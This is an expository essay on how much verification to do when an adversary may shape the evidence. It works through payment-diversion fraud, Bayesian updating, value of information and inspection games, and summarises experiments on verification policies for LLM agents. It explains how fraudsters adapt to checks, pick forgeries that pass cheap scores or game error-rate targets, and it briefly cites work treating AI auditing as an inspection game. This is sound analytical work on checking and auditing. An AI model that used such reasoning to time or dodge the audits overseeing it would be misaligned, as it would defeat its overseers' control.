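# Verification budgets in hostile settings: how many checks to make, how long to wait, and what checking is worth

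## Checking information when someone may want you to be wrong

Verification means finding out whether a claim is true before acting on it. It takes money, effort and time, so hardly anyone who relies on other people's claims can check them all. They check some, take others on trust, and at some point stop and decide. Decision theory has a well-developed account of how much checking is sensible when errors are accidental. That account needs changes in a hostile setting, where someone gains from the error and can shape what the decision-maker sees. Arms inspectors, auditors and accounts departments all work in hostile settings at least sometimes.

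A verification, or check, is an act that takes time, money or effort and returns evidence on whether a claim is true. The checker is the party who verifies before deciding, and the adversary is the party who gains if the checker accepts a false claim. A verification budget is the limit on checking before a decision, measured by the number of checks, the money or effort they take, and the time they take.

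### An invoice and a new bank account

At ten in the morning, an accounts clerk at a manufacturing firm opens an email from a supplier the firm has used for years. An invoice for $200,000 is due today. The email says the supplier has changed banks and asks for payment into the new account. The firm ordered the goods and owes the money, so the only doubt is whether the new account belongs to the supplier. The firm's bank sends no same-day transfers after four in the afternoon.

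Police call the fraudulent version of this email business email compromise or payment diversion fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion of losses to business email compromise in 2025, second only to investment fraud. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Business Email Compromise Scams* (2026) describes the clerk's exact situation and counts at least 66 cases between January and late May, with losses of at least 19 million Singapore dollars. The average is almost 290,000 Singapore dollars a case, so the invoice in the example is not unusual.

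The clerk can pay or can abstain, which means declining to act on the claim. Suppose that late payment costs the firm $1,000 per working day in fees and held-up deliveries, and that settling the matter by letter and in person takes five working days. Abstaining then costs $5,000. The clerk can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is acting on a false claim, in which case the firm sends a thief $200,000 and, we assume for simplicity, recovers none of it. False rejection is refusing a true claim, in which case the firm loses $5,000 by holding back a payment it could safely have made. The assumption of total loss is only slightly pessimistic. CBS News reported that when the city of Baltimore paid $376,213 into an impostor's account in January 2021, the bank froze the account with $38,730 left in it.

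Before deciding, the clerk can make any of four checks. The figures are invented.

| Check | Cost | Delay | False requests that pass | Genuine requests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the email's headers | $5 | 5 minutes | 60% | 5% |
| Calling a known number | $50 | 1 hour | 5% | 10% |
| Asking the bank | $20 | 15 minutes | 20% | 10% |
| Waiting a day | $1,000 | 1 working day | 70% | 2% |

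Email headers record who sent a message and by what route. Reading them exposes an address that differs from the supplier's by a letter or two, but not a thief who writes from the supplier's own hijacked account, a method the Singapore police also describe. In Scamwatch's *Business email compromise victim*, a case published on the Australian government's scam site, a business confirmed that the sender's address matched its supplier's but still lost the money.

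The call is a much stronger check, provided that the number comes from the firm's own files, because whoever wrote the email may also have chosen the number printed in it. For this reason, Report Fraud's *Criminals steal £101 million through Payment Diversion Fraud*, a notice from the British fraud reporting service, tells payers to use "established contact details". One genuine request in ten fails this check because the person who answers the phone doesn't know about the change of bank.

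Kiwibank's *Altered invoice scams* describes Confirmation of Payee, the usual service for checking an account with the bank. The bank compares only the name of the account's owner with the name the payer typed in. The check may therefore pass a thief who has opened an account under a similar name, or fail an honest supplier that banks under its parent company's name.

Waiting before paying can produce evidence. An unpaid supplier may call to ask where its money is, and the clerk can then ask about the account. But waiting a single day won't expose most frauds. A town in South Carolina sent $545,000 to a fake contractor and found out weeks later, according to the National Law Review's *$545,000 Wire Fraud Raises the Stakes for Contract Payments* (2026).

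Money is hardly a constraint for this one invoice. Checking the headers, making the call and checking with the bank cost $75 in total and take 80 minutes, which leaves plenty of time before four o'clock. Waiting until tomorrow isn't an option because the time budget ends today. The number of checks starts to matter when similar emails arrive every day, or when someone else sets the number, as the parties to an arms treaty do when they agree on an inspection quota.

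### Bayes' rule on the phone call

How much a successful call should reassure the clerk depends on the prior probability, which is the probability that the claim is false before the check. The Singapore police describe requests to change a vendor's bank details as "generally uncommon" and advise staff to treat them as a warning sign, so the prior should be well above the share of fraud among ordinary invoices. We assume it is 10%. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability, which is the probability that the claim is false after the check.

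Suppose the clerk receives 1,000 such emails, 900 genuine and 100 fraudulent, and calls about every one. Then 810 of the genuine requests (90%) and 5 of the fraudulent ones (5%) pass. The probability of fraud after a successful call is therefore 5/815, or about 0.6%.

In symbols, let *p* be the prior probability that the claim is false, *m* the share of false claims that pass the check, and *f* the share of true claims that fail it. Then

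P(false, given a pass) = *pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)] = 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.81) ≈ 0.6%.

A failed call is weaker evidence of fraud than people tend to think. Among the 1,000 emails, the call fails for 95 fraudulent requests and 90 genuine ones, so the probability of fraud after a failed call is 95/185, about 51%. If the clerk withholds payment after every failed call, nearly half of the refused requests will be genuine. If the prior probability of fraud were 1% instead of 10%, the probability after a failed call would be below 9%.

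*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule but simplifies it by using a single reliability figure for both kinds of error. It is better for the clerk to keep *m* and *f* separate, because they have different causes and a thief has far more influence over *m*, the share of frauds that get through, than over *f*, which depends on what happens when an honest supplier answers the phone.

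### Noise and hostility

Wang and colleagues study software agents that act on records saved in earlier sessions, such as a shipping address that a user gave sixty days ago. The address may be wrong by now, because people move. Anyone with enough old records can estimate how often they move, and that rate does not change if an agent stops checking addresses. The source is noisy, meaning that it produces errors that do not depend on what the checker does.

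The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, drew the contrast with two devils. The Augustinian devil is disorder. He may be very hard to understand, but he does not change his ways once someone has understood him. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win, so he hides his policy and changes it as soon as he suspects that anyone has found it out. A physicist faces only the Augustinian devil, so he "has all the time in the world" and need not fear that nature will learn his methods. A chess player does have to fear that his opponent will learn his methods, and one careless move can lose him the game, so his worst moments count for more than his best. Wiener thought that scientists were easily fooled in war and politics because they were used to an honourable enemy.

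The clerk's table treats error rates as fixed, as a physicist's table would, and that is a weakness in a hostile setting. Suppose the 60% of frauds that pass a header check come from hijacked mailboxes, and the other 40% come from lookalike addresses. If thieves learn that firms now read headers, those who can will hijack mailboxes, and the 60% will rise. Once it reaches 100%, reading headers catches no frauds. A few honest suppliers have untidy headers, so only 855 of the 900 genuine requests pass, along with all 100 frauds. A pass then slightly raises the probability of fraud, from 10% to about 10.5%.

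An impostor can also control the phone call used to check a request. In the Baltimore case, someone claiming to be the vendor's chief financial officer rang the city's finance department to discuss the change of account, and the payment went out two days later. CBS News reports that a receiving bank had already flagged an earlier transfer and returned the money, after which the impostor came back with an account at another bank. Hurley (2026), in *Coalition report reveals fund transfer fraudsters going straight to the bank*, reports that the head of incident response at Coalition, a cyber insurer that handled more than 4,000 claims in 2025, named impersonation by phone as the biggest change of the year. In one in five of the transfer frauds, thieves sent their instructions directly to the bank, and some could answer the bank's identity questions. Report Fraud adds that criminals can now use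 artificial intelligence to imitate voices and video calls.

None of this gives a new figure for the clerk's table, since losses reported to an insurer or the police reveal little about the frauds that a call stopped. But it is clear enough that a successful call is less reassuring when thieves have prepared for it. Suppose they prepare so well that half of the false requests pass, up from 5%. Then 50 of the 860 requests that pass are frauds, a posterior probability of 5.8%. That is more than nine times the earlier probability, although the clerk makes the same call, at the same cost of $50, and hears the same answer.

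In a hostile setting, the error rate depends on what the adversary expects the checker to do. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) formalizes this, starting with an ordinary statistical test in which an inspector uses data to decide whether a violation has occurred. The test becomes a game when the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide an illegal act. The inspector can then no longer look up the error rate beforehand, because it depends on the choices of both sides.

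Several habits that work well when errors are random become unsafe against a thief for the same reason. One is repeating a check. Two calls that each miss 5% of frauds together miss only 0.25% if their errors are independent, but if the thief controls the phone line, the second call misses whatever the first one missed. Another is trusting a good record. A hundred small invoices paid without trouble would be strong evidence about a source that makes only random errors, but the National Law Review describes thieves who watch a real exchange of emails and step in when a payment is due. The small invoices may have gone well because nobody thought them worth stealing. The prior probability of fraud also depends on how much a firm checks. Report Fraud suggests that smaller organisations may be more vulnerable because they put fewer resources into verifying payments, and a thief who knows which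 firms never call has good reason to write to those firms first.

Some adversaries have limited means, unlike Wiener's Manichaean devil. Someone who sends the same false invoice to ten thousand firms does not know what any one of them checks, and to the clerk who receives it, the invoice is much like noise. Adapting to a check also takes effort. Taking over a supplier's telephone is harder than registering a lookalike address, so a check that forces thieves to take over the telephone keeps some of its value even after they have heard of it. How hostile a setting is depends on how much the adversary can learn about the checks and how easily he can adapt to them.

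### Permission, time and reliability

People who ask how much to verify are often asking three questions at once: which checks the checker may make, how long the decision can wait, and how much reliability is worth the effort.

The clerk may ask the bank whether a name matches an account number, but may not log in to the supplier's mailbox to look for an intruder. Few checks would be more informative, but a larger budget would not give the clerk permission. Waiting costs nothing until four o'clock and $1,000 a working day after that, regardless of how good the available checks are. Time also matters after a mistake, and IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) urges victims to contact their bank at once and request a recall of the funds. Whether the call is worth $50 on top of the bank's answer depends on how reliable the checks are, which matters only for checks that the clerk is allowed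 to make and has time to make.

The number of checks allowed, the time available and the value placed on checking are easy to confuse because a problem with any of them can lead to a payment that nobody checked. If the supplier's contract allows queries only by email, the firm would have to renegotiate the contract. If nobody answered the phone before the payment was due at four, it would have to renegotiate the due date. Reconsidering how much checking is worth would help only if the clerk had judged that the call was not worth an hour. An adversary can also manipulate all three. The National Law Review's list of warning signs includes unusual urgency, which shortens the wait; a refusal to speak by phone, which removes a check; and a slightly altered email domain, which works if the clerk reads the address carelessly.

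Arms control researchers took up all three questions early. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) date the first mathematical work to about 1961 to 1968, when game theorists studied how to police a ban on nuclear tests and diplomats, in 1963, were disputing how many inspections such a ban should allow. That work paid less attention to measurement errors. Researchers brought in statistical decision theory after 1968, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the need to account for nuclear material. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) builds on a model by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. He also cites separate studies of false alarms and missed violations, and of cases where it matters how soon the inspector detects a violation. Social epistemologists, philosophers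 who study how people come to know things through one another, took up the same problems later, for example in C. Thi Nguyen's account of hostile environments.

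## When a check is worth its cost

The clerk has a $200,000 invoice and a 10% chance that the request is fraudulent, so paying at once has an expected loss of $20,000. Abstaining costs $5,000 whether the request is genuine or not, so a clerk who couldn't check should abstain. Making the phone call first is a better option, even though 5% of fraudulent requests pass it and 10% of genuine ones fail. This table splits the expected loss of each choice by the result of the call.

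| Result of the call | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds (81.5% of calls) | $1,000 | $4,075 |
| Fails (18.5% of calls) | $19,000 | $925 |
| Total | $20,000 | $5,000 |

The clerk does best to pay if the call succeeds and abstain if it fails, which lowers the expected loss from $5,000 to $1,925. The value of a check is the expected improvement in the decision, before subtracting the check's cost. The call is therefore worth $5,000 − $1,925 = $3,075, and it costs $50.

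### A check must be able to change the decision

The call has value only because the clerk would act differently depending on the result. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out this principle in 1966, and Wang and colleagues build their work on software agents around it.

Bayes' rule guarantees that a check, averaged over its possible results, leaves the expected loss from any fixed action unchanged. A successful call lowers the expected loss from paying from $20,000 to about $1,230, but a failed call raises it to about $102,700, and the average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is exactly $20,000. If the call is scored by the average reduction in this loss minus its own cost, the score is always −$50. As Wang and colleagues point out, a program that checked only when this score was positive would never check anything.

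Howard's principle can also rule out very cheap checks. Reading the email's headers costs $5, but 60% of frauds pass, and the expected loss from paying after a pass is still about $13,000. The clerk would abstain whatever the headers showed, so reading them is worth nothing for this invoice. Waiting a day is worthless for the same reason. Asking the bank is worth $150, because paying after a pass is only slightly better than abstaining.

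Reading the headers becomes useful when the clerk also asks the bank. If the clerk pays only when both checks pass, the pair is worth about $1,500, provided that their errors are independent. Someone who valued each check separately would have rejected the header check at the start.

Thieves can also make a check worthless by preparing for it. If half of the false requests pass the call, a request that passes still has a 5.8% chance of being fraudulent, and the expected loss from paying it is about $11,600. The clerk should then abstain even after a successful call, so there is no reason to make it. For this invoice, the call becomes worthless once about 21% of false requests can pass it.

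### Acting, checking and refusing

Wang and colleagues ask what happens when only the possible loss grows. Take a claim with a 0.1 chance of being false, a refusal cost of 100, and a check that costs 5 and has a reliability of 0.95, so 5% of false claims pass and 5% of true claims fail. Let *L* be the loss from acting on a false claim.

Acting at once costs 0.1*L* on average, and refusing costs 100. The third option is to check the claim, then act if it passes and refuse if it fails. The claim fails the check with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14, which adds 14 in refusal costs. The claim is false but passes with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which adds 0.005*L*. With the check's own cost of 5, the average total is 19 + 0.005*L*.

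| Possible loss | Act at once | Check and follow the result | Refuse at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 19.5 | 100 | Act |
| 1,000 | 100 | 24 | 100 | Check |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 69 | 100 | Check |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 119 | 100 | Refuse |

Acting and checking cost the same when 0.1*L* = 19 + 0.005*L*, which gives *L* = 200. Checking and refusing cost the same when 19 + 0.005*L* = 100, which gives *L* = 16,200. The agent should act without checking when *L* is below 200, check when it is between 200 and 16,200, and refuse without checking when it is higher.

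Below the lower limit, the possible loss is too small to justify a check. Above the upper limit, the possible loss is too large for a check to help enough. A pass leaves a 0.6% chance that the claim is false, and when the possible loss is above 17,200, that risk is too high for the agent to act whatever the result. Between 16,200 and 17,200, a pass would change the decision, but the gain is less than the 5 that the check costs. Checking is worth most at a possible loss of 1,000, where acting and refusing are equally good, and its value falls as the loss rises from there.

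The same reasoning works when the two error rates differ. Let *p* be the prior probability that the claim is false, *m* the share of false claims that pass, *F* the overall probability that the check fails, *A* the cost of abstaining and *c* the cost of the check. If checking is ever worthwhile, it is so for losses between

(*c* + *FA*) / [*p*(1 − *m*)] and [(1 − *F*)*A* − *c*] / (*pm*).

The upper limit has *m* in the denominator, so it is very sensitive to the false claims that get through. Increasing the reliability in the example from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the upper limit from 16,200 to 84,200. With a perfect check, *m* is zero and the limit can disappear, because checking then costs 5 + 10 = 15 however large the possible loss is. A perfect check saves the agent from refusing true claims, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 on average, so if the check costs 90 or more, refusing at once is at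 least as good when the stakes are high.

For the clerk, with an abstaining cost of $5,000, the call is worth making on invoices from about $10,300 to $805,000. If thieves prepare until half of their requests pass, the range shrinks to between $15,000 and $85,000, and refusing the $200,000 invoice becomes the better choice. A thief who learns that the firm never calls about invoices under $10,300 will ask for $10,000, which makes the 10% prior far too low for invoices of that size. The firm would then have to call about some small invoices at random, at a rate that depends on the thief's incentives as well as its own.

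### A test with software agents

Wang and colleagues tested their approach in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which a language model does tasks such as sending messages and changing device settings. The model relied on saved records, and in most cases the researchers had secretly changed something after the model saved them. Before each action, a program called AMV-Guard estimated how likely the relevant records were to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. It then let the action proceed, made a check or abstained.

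The researchers compared AMV-Guard with five other policies on 640 test cases, running each case three times. "Always proceed" makes no checks. "Always verify" makes every usable check within its budget, then proceeds unless something remains uncheckable. It does not weigh the remaining risk against the loss. EnvProbe adapts an earlier method for probing the environment, and CTA adapts one for deciding whether information is worth the resources needed to get it. AMV-Static uses the same estimates as AMV-Guard but chooses its checks in advance and does not reconsider after each result.

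| Policy | Cases with a harmful action approved | Cases in which an approved action ran (coverage) | Mean checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Always verify | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 |
| EnvProbe | 49.0% | 87.0% | 2.02 |
| CTA | 63.6% | 96.9% | 0.12 |
| AMV-Static | 0% | 38.8% | 1.84 |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 |

AMV-Guard cut the cost of checking by 34% compared with AMV-Static, the fairest comparison, with no increase in harmful approvals. Its low coverage is a smaller drawback than it looks, because two-thirds of the proposed actions were harmful and it approved all the safe ones. Overall, 7.0% of cases ended in harm, including those caused by mistakes in the model's own plans, which AMV-Guard was not meant to catch. "Always verify" had a higher checking cost and still approved many harmful actions, largely because its rule for what to do after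 a check was so crude.

In development tests, a version that valued checks only one at a time let through 17% of safe actions. Looking two checks ahead raised that to 100%, but it also raised the mean cost from 0.06 to 1.21.

A separate experiment changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. At the high level it approved no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the loss approved them in 64.2% of cases. At the medium level, however, AMV-Guard did no better than that version.

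The results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment with 100 tasks. AMV-Guard approved harmful actions there in 7.9% of cases. It spent 21% less on checking than AMV-Static but completed slightly fewer tasks, 28.0% against 30.5%. Both environments are also noisy rather than hostile. The researchers planted the errors beforehand and gave the program a reliability figure for each check, which an attacker would not provide.

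### A cheap check backed by an expensive one

Many checkers have a quick check that is often wrong and a slow one that they trust. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when the quick one is enough. Their quick check gives each claim a score from 0 to 1, and they treat the slow check's verdict as correct. After seeing the score, the checker can accept the claim, reject it or run the slow check.

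Suppose the score *w* is the probability that the claim is true, and the firm can send someone to the supplier's office the same day for $500. Paying the $200,000 invoice has an expected loss of $200,000 × (1 − *w*). Rejecting it has an expected loss of $5,000 × *w*, since Kiyani and colleagues count a loss for a rejection only if the claim is true. The visit costs $500 whether or not the claim is true. The clerk should therefore reject the invoice if the score is below 0.1, pay it if the score is above 0.9975, and send someone if the score is in between. For a $10,000 invoice, the upper threshold drops to 0.95. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a rule with two thresholds like these is always among the best available, provided that the cheap check is calibrated.

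A check is calibrated if its scores match how often the claims are true, so that, for example, 80% of the claims with a score of 0.8 are true. If 90% of requests are genuine, a check that gives every request a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the clerk tell which requests are genuine. A useful check must also be sharp, meaning that many of its scores are close to 0 or 1. The sharper the scores, the fewer claims fall between the thresholds and need the more demanding check.

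Calibration is a strong assumption, and Kiyani and colleagues offer an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that doesn't require it. The user sets a target for each kind of error, such as accepting no more than 5% of false claims. The algorithm starts with provisional thresholds and adjusts them whenever it uses the expensive check. When that check finds a false claim, the acceptance threshold rises if the claim scored above it and falls by a nineteenth as much if the claim scored below it. These adjustments balance when 5% of false claims score above the threshold. True claims move the rejection threshold in a similar way.

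The algorithm also sends a small random share of the highest- and lowest-scoring claims to the expensive check, and gives those results extra weight to make up for their rarity. Without these checks, it might keep accepting false claims undetected.

Kiyani and colleagues tried this on small Sudoku puzzles. One language model proposed moves and another scored them. The resource-intensive check was a program that compared moves with the solution.

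| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Expensive check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

Expensive checks helped most in the middle of the table, where going from 0.76 to 2.06 checks per puzzle raised the share solved by 5.9 percentage points. Going from 2.87 to 5.32 added only 1.1. On the hardest mathematics problems tested, the lightweight scores were less informative and the savings smaller. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 expensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when it checked everything.

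With a 5% target, the measured error rates were between 4.3% and 5.4%. The mathematical guarantee is much looser. With random checks on a tenth of the high and low scorers and a typical step size of 0.05, it only limits the error rate to about 15% after 10,000 false claims, at 95% confidence.

### When the adversary chooses the claims

A check is calibrated only for a particular mix of claims, and an adversary can change the mix. Suppose that 1,000 requests score 0.96 and 960 of them are genuine, as the score implies. A thief then sends 200 false requests, chosen because they also score 0.96. Now only 80% of the 1,200 requests are genuine. The clerk, whose threshold for a $10,000 invoice is 0.95, still pays them all without a visit. The expected loss on each is $2,000, while a visit would have cost $500.

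Finding such requests is easy for anyone who can run the quick check in private. If only 2% of false requests score above 0.95, a thief who drafts 100 of them has an 87% chance that at least one will. He then sends only that one. The 2% rate describes false requests in general, but it is almost useless for judging a request that someone selected because it passes.

Making the expensive check at random helps because the thief cannot choose requests that will avoid it. If the clerk sends someone to investigate 5% of the high scorers, the visits will expose about 12 of the 240 false requests, enough to show that something is wrong with the scores. The algorithm would then raise its acceptance threshold. A thief who sends 50 false requests has only about an 8% chance of avoiding a visit entirely.

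The algorithm's guarantee formally holds against an adversary, since Kiyani and colleagues make no assumptions about where the claims come from and allow each to depend on earlier results. But it limits the share of false claims that the checker accepts, and a thief can lower that share by adding false claims that are easy to reject. If he sends 95 absurd requests along with five excellent forgeries, the checker can pay all five and still meet a 5% target. A stolen $200,000 also counts as one error, the same as a stolen $200. A firm using this method against thieves would need to make random visits more often for large invoices, or set separate targets for them.

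### Free evidence and an opponent who is watching

If the phone call were free, the clerk could not expect to do better by skipping it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the action with the highest expected value, but the idea is older. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note.

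Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof, and the table at the start of this discussion of the call already contains an example. A clerk who makes the call can take the smaller loss in each row, $1,000 and $925. A clerk who doesn't has to take one column for both rows, at $20,000 or $5,000. Choosing row by row can't be worse, because the clerk is free to choose the same column twice. In symbols, if *g*(*k*, *j*) is what result *k* contributes to the expected value of action *j*, then

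Σ*ₖ* max*ⱼ* *g*(*k*, *j*) ≥ max*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *g*(*k*, *j*).

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the evidence will help every time, and five of every 815 successful calls still lead the clerk to pay a thief. Ahmed and Salow also stress in *Don't Look Now* that evidence is "free" only if getting it takes no money, time or lost opportunities, so a call that makes the clerk miss the four o'clock deadline is not free.

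Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker will handle the evidence well. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, so he arranged not to hear it, or at least not to be able to act on it. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people who are unsure whether they will update by Bayes' rule can be right to turn down free information. Similarly, a clerk who knows that a persuasive caller might fool them has good reason not to take the thief's calls.

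Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which checking does harm even without an opponent. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and an observer can judge the hand's position only to within one step on either side. If the hand is at 53, an observer who glances at it can only narrow the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, although the true position is odd. Wherever the hand is, a glance makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look twice as likely as the right one, so someone betting on the answer should not look. The argument depends on the disputed idea that people cannot always tell exactly what their evidence is.

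In a hostile setting, the most important assumption is that checking something does not change it. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. An opponent can cause the same kind of failure. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* notes that competitors may change their behavior because someone has run an experiment.

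Suppose the clerk first emails the supplier, at no cost, to ask whether the new account is real. A thief who controls the mailbox replies that it is. An honest supplier would have said the same, so the clerk learns nothing, but the thief learns that a phone call is probably next. If thieves use this warning to prepare, and the share of false requests that pass the call rises from 5% to 50%, the call loses its entire $3,075 value. The clerk can then skip the call and save $50, so the free email leaves the firm $3,025 worse off in expectation.

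The opponent doesn't need to see the inquiry if he knows it took place. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, works through a game devised by Martin Osborne. Two players don't know which of two equally likely states they are in. The first player can trust the second or protect himself. If he trusts her, she can play safe, which gives them 2 each, or gamble on one of the states. If she gambles, he gets nothing, and she gets 3 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. If he protects himself, he gets 1 and she gets at most 1.5.

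When she doesn't know the state, gambling would get her only 1.5 on average, so she plays safe, he trusts her, and both get 2. If he knows she has learned the state, he expects her to take the 3, so he protects himself and she gets at most 1.5. If she had learned it in secret, she could have taken the 3.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that such examples compare two different games. He argues that if both situations belong to one larger game and only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off. His argument fits the secret version of Osborne's game, and it suggests that the second player is hurt because the first player knows she looked. This distinction is useful when a checker can inquire quietly, but not when others can easily see or predict the inquiries.

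Economists have found that such cases are common. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) show that information can benefit all the players, only the one who receives it, only the one who doesn't, or nobody. The exception, under certain conditions, is zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The clerk's problem is not quite zero-sum, because late fees hurt the firm without enriching the thief. *Value of information in noncooperative games (2014)* proves that the marginal value of information can be negative in almost any game, unless something restricts how the game may change.

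An opponent's knowledge can also help the checker, since thieves may avoid a firm known to call. The $3,075 figure doesn't include this benefit, because the calculation holds the prior fixed at 10%.

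## Timing a limited number of checks against one opponent

If thieves avoid firms that call to check, clerks may stop calling, and the thieves can then return. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. In its simplest form, one party decides once whether to break a rule, and the other decides at the same time whether to check.

Suppose a violator gains 10 if nobody checks and loses 90 if the checker catches him. A check costs the checker 5 and always catches a violation in time to prevent a loss of 100.

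| | He breaks the rule | He obeys |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | She loses 5, he loses 90 | She loses 5, he gets 0 |
| She doesn't check | She loses 100, he gains 10 | Both get 0 |

If she always checks, he obeys, so she could save her 5 by not checking. But if she never checks, he breaks the rule, so she should check. The only stable outcome is for both to use mixed strategies, choosing their actions at random with fixed probabilities. Each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its actions, since a player who preferred one action would always choose it.

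If she checks with probability *y*, breaking the rule gains him 10 − 100*y* on average, which is zero when *y* is 10%. If he breaks the rule with probability *x*, going without a check costs her 100*x*, which equals the 5 she would pay for a check when *x* is 5%. In general, with a gain *g* from an undetected violation, a cost *d* to a violator who gets caught, a checking cost *c* and an avertable loss *L*,

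checking rate = *g* / (*g* + *d*) and violation rate = *c* / *L*.

The 5% is a prior like the clerk's, except that the game now determines it. At that prior, a check is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, which equals its cost.

### Heavier penalties

If the violator's penalty for getting caught rises from 90 to 190, the checking rate falls from 10% to 5%. The violation rate stays at 5% because it depends only on the checker's cost and loss. She makes half as many checks, but her average loss is still 5 because more of the violations get through.

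Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, drew this conclusion about speeding drivers and the police. He called treating an opponent as noise the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". A heavier fine slows drivers at first. Patrols then catch too few people to be worth the trouble, so the police cut them back, and violations return to their old rate. Tsebelis showed that rewarding people for obeying the law has the same effect. In this model, the way to reduce violations is to make checks cheaper. Lowering the cost of a check from 5 to 2 brings the violation rate down to 2%.

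Laboratory experiments support only half of this prediction. Rauhut (2009) designed an experiment to test it in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, and further laboratory tests followed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which treats the auditing of an AI system as an inspection game, reports that in these experiments heavier punishment reduces inspection but also affects offenders more than the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009) attribute this to limited strategic reasoning in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. People who think only a step or two ahead notice the heavier penalty but don't work out that inspectors will relax because of it.

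In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulate players who copy whoever is doing better instead of reasoning about what to do. In very large populations, crime and inspection rates cycle endlessly around their equilibrium values. In small ones, chance eventually eliminates one kind of behavior. Crime is more likely to be eliminated when the penalty is high or, surprisingly, when it is barely larger than the gain from crime, and least likely when the penalty is in between. When inspectors are very scarce, the penalty stops mattering, and crime takes over if its initial rate is below *c*/*L*. Inspectors do worse than non-inspectors at that rate, so the few inspectors all stop, and there are none left to copy when crime rises. Because the simulated players are imitators, we can learn little from them about a single calculating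 opponent. But the results suggest that the paradox depends on players responding fully to each other and having enough time to do so.

### Announcing the checks in advance

The paradox also depends on the checker being unable to commit, which means announcing a checking policy in advance and being bound to follow it. If she commits to a 10.1% chance of a check, he loses 0.1 on average by breaking the rule, so he obeys. She loses about 0.5 on average from checking, a tenth of what she loses without commitment. With commitment, the penalty also works as people expect. If he loses 190 when caught, she can deter him with a rate just above 5%, which halves her average loss from checking.

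Once he obeys, her checks never find anything, and she would save 5 each time she quietly skipped one. The announcement deters him only while he believes she will still carry out the checks.

### Dresher's game

A checker who has fewer checks than periods to cover must decide when to check. In the RAND memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied this problem for treaties that limit the number of inspections, such as inspections of seismic events that could be secret nuclear tests.

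The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection and one intended violation. The inspector loses 1 to the violator if a violation succeeds and gains 1 from him if she catches it. If she inspects in the first period and finds nothing, he is free to violate in the second, but if she saves the inspection, he can't safely do so. Inspecting at once with probability 1/3 guarantees her the best average result. If he violates immediately, she gets 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average. If he waits, she has already used the inspection with probability 1/3 and then loses 1, so her average is again −1/3.

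von Stengel solves a much more general version, with *n* periods, *m* inspections and up to *k* violations. The violator sees every visit. His first successful violation earns him *r*ₖ, the next *r*ₖ₋₁, and so on down to *r*₁. If the inspector catches him, he pays *b* times the reward he was trying for and the game ends. Let *v*(*n*, *m*, *k*) be the game's value, the average payoff to the inspector when both sides play as well as they can. Her payoffs in the first period are then as follows.

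| | He obeys | He violates |
|---|---|---|
| She inspects | *v*(*n*−1, *m*−1, *k*) | *b* *r*ₖ |
| She doesn't inspect | *v*(*n*−1, *m*, *k*) | *v*(*n*−1, *m*, *k*−1) − *r*ₖ |

Three of the four cells contain the value of a shorter game, so anyone can work backwards from the end. The value is zero when she has enough inspections for every remaining period. When she has none, she loses all the rewards he still has time to collect. Writing C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*, von Stengel proves that

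*v*(*n*, *m*, *k*) = −*t*(*n*, *m*, *k*) / *s*(*n*, *m*),

where *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) *b*ᵐ⁻ⁱ for *i* from 0 to *m*, and *t*(*n*, *m*, *k*) is the sum of *r*ₖ₊₁₋ᵢ C(*n*−*i*, *m*) for *i* from 1 to *k*. While she has some inspections left, but fewer than the remaining periods, she should inspect in the current period with probability

*s*(*n*−1, *m*−1) / *s*(*n*, *m*).

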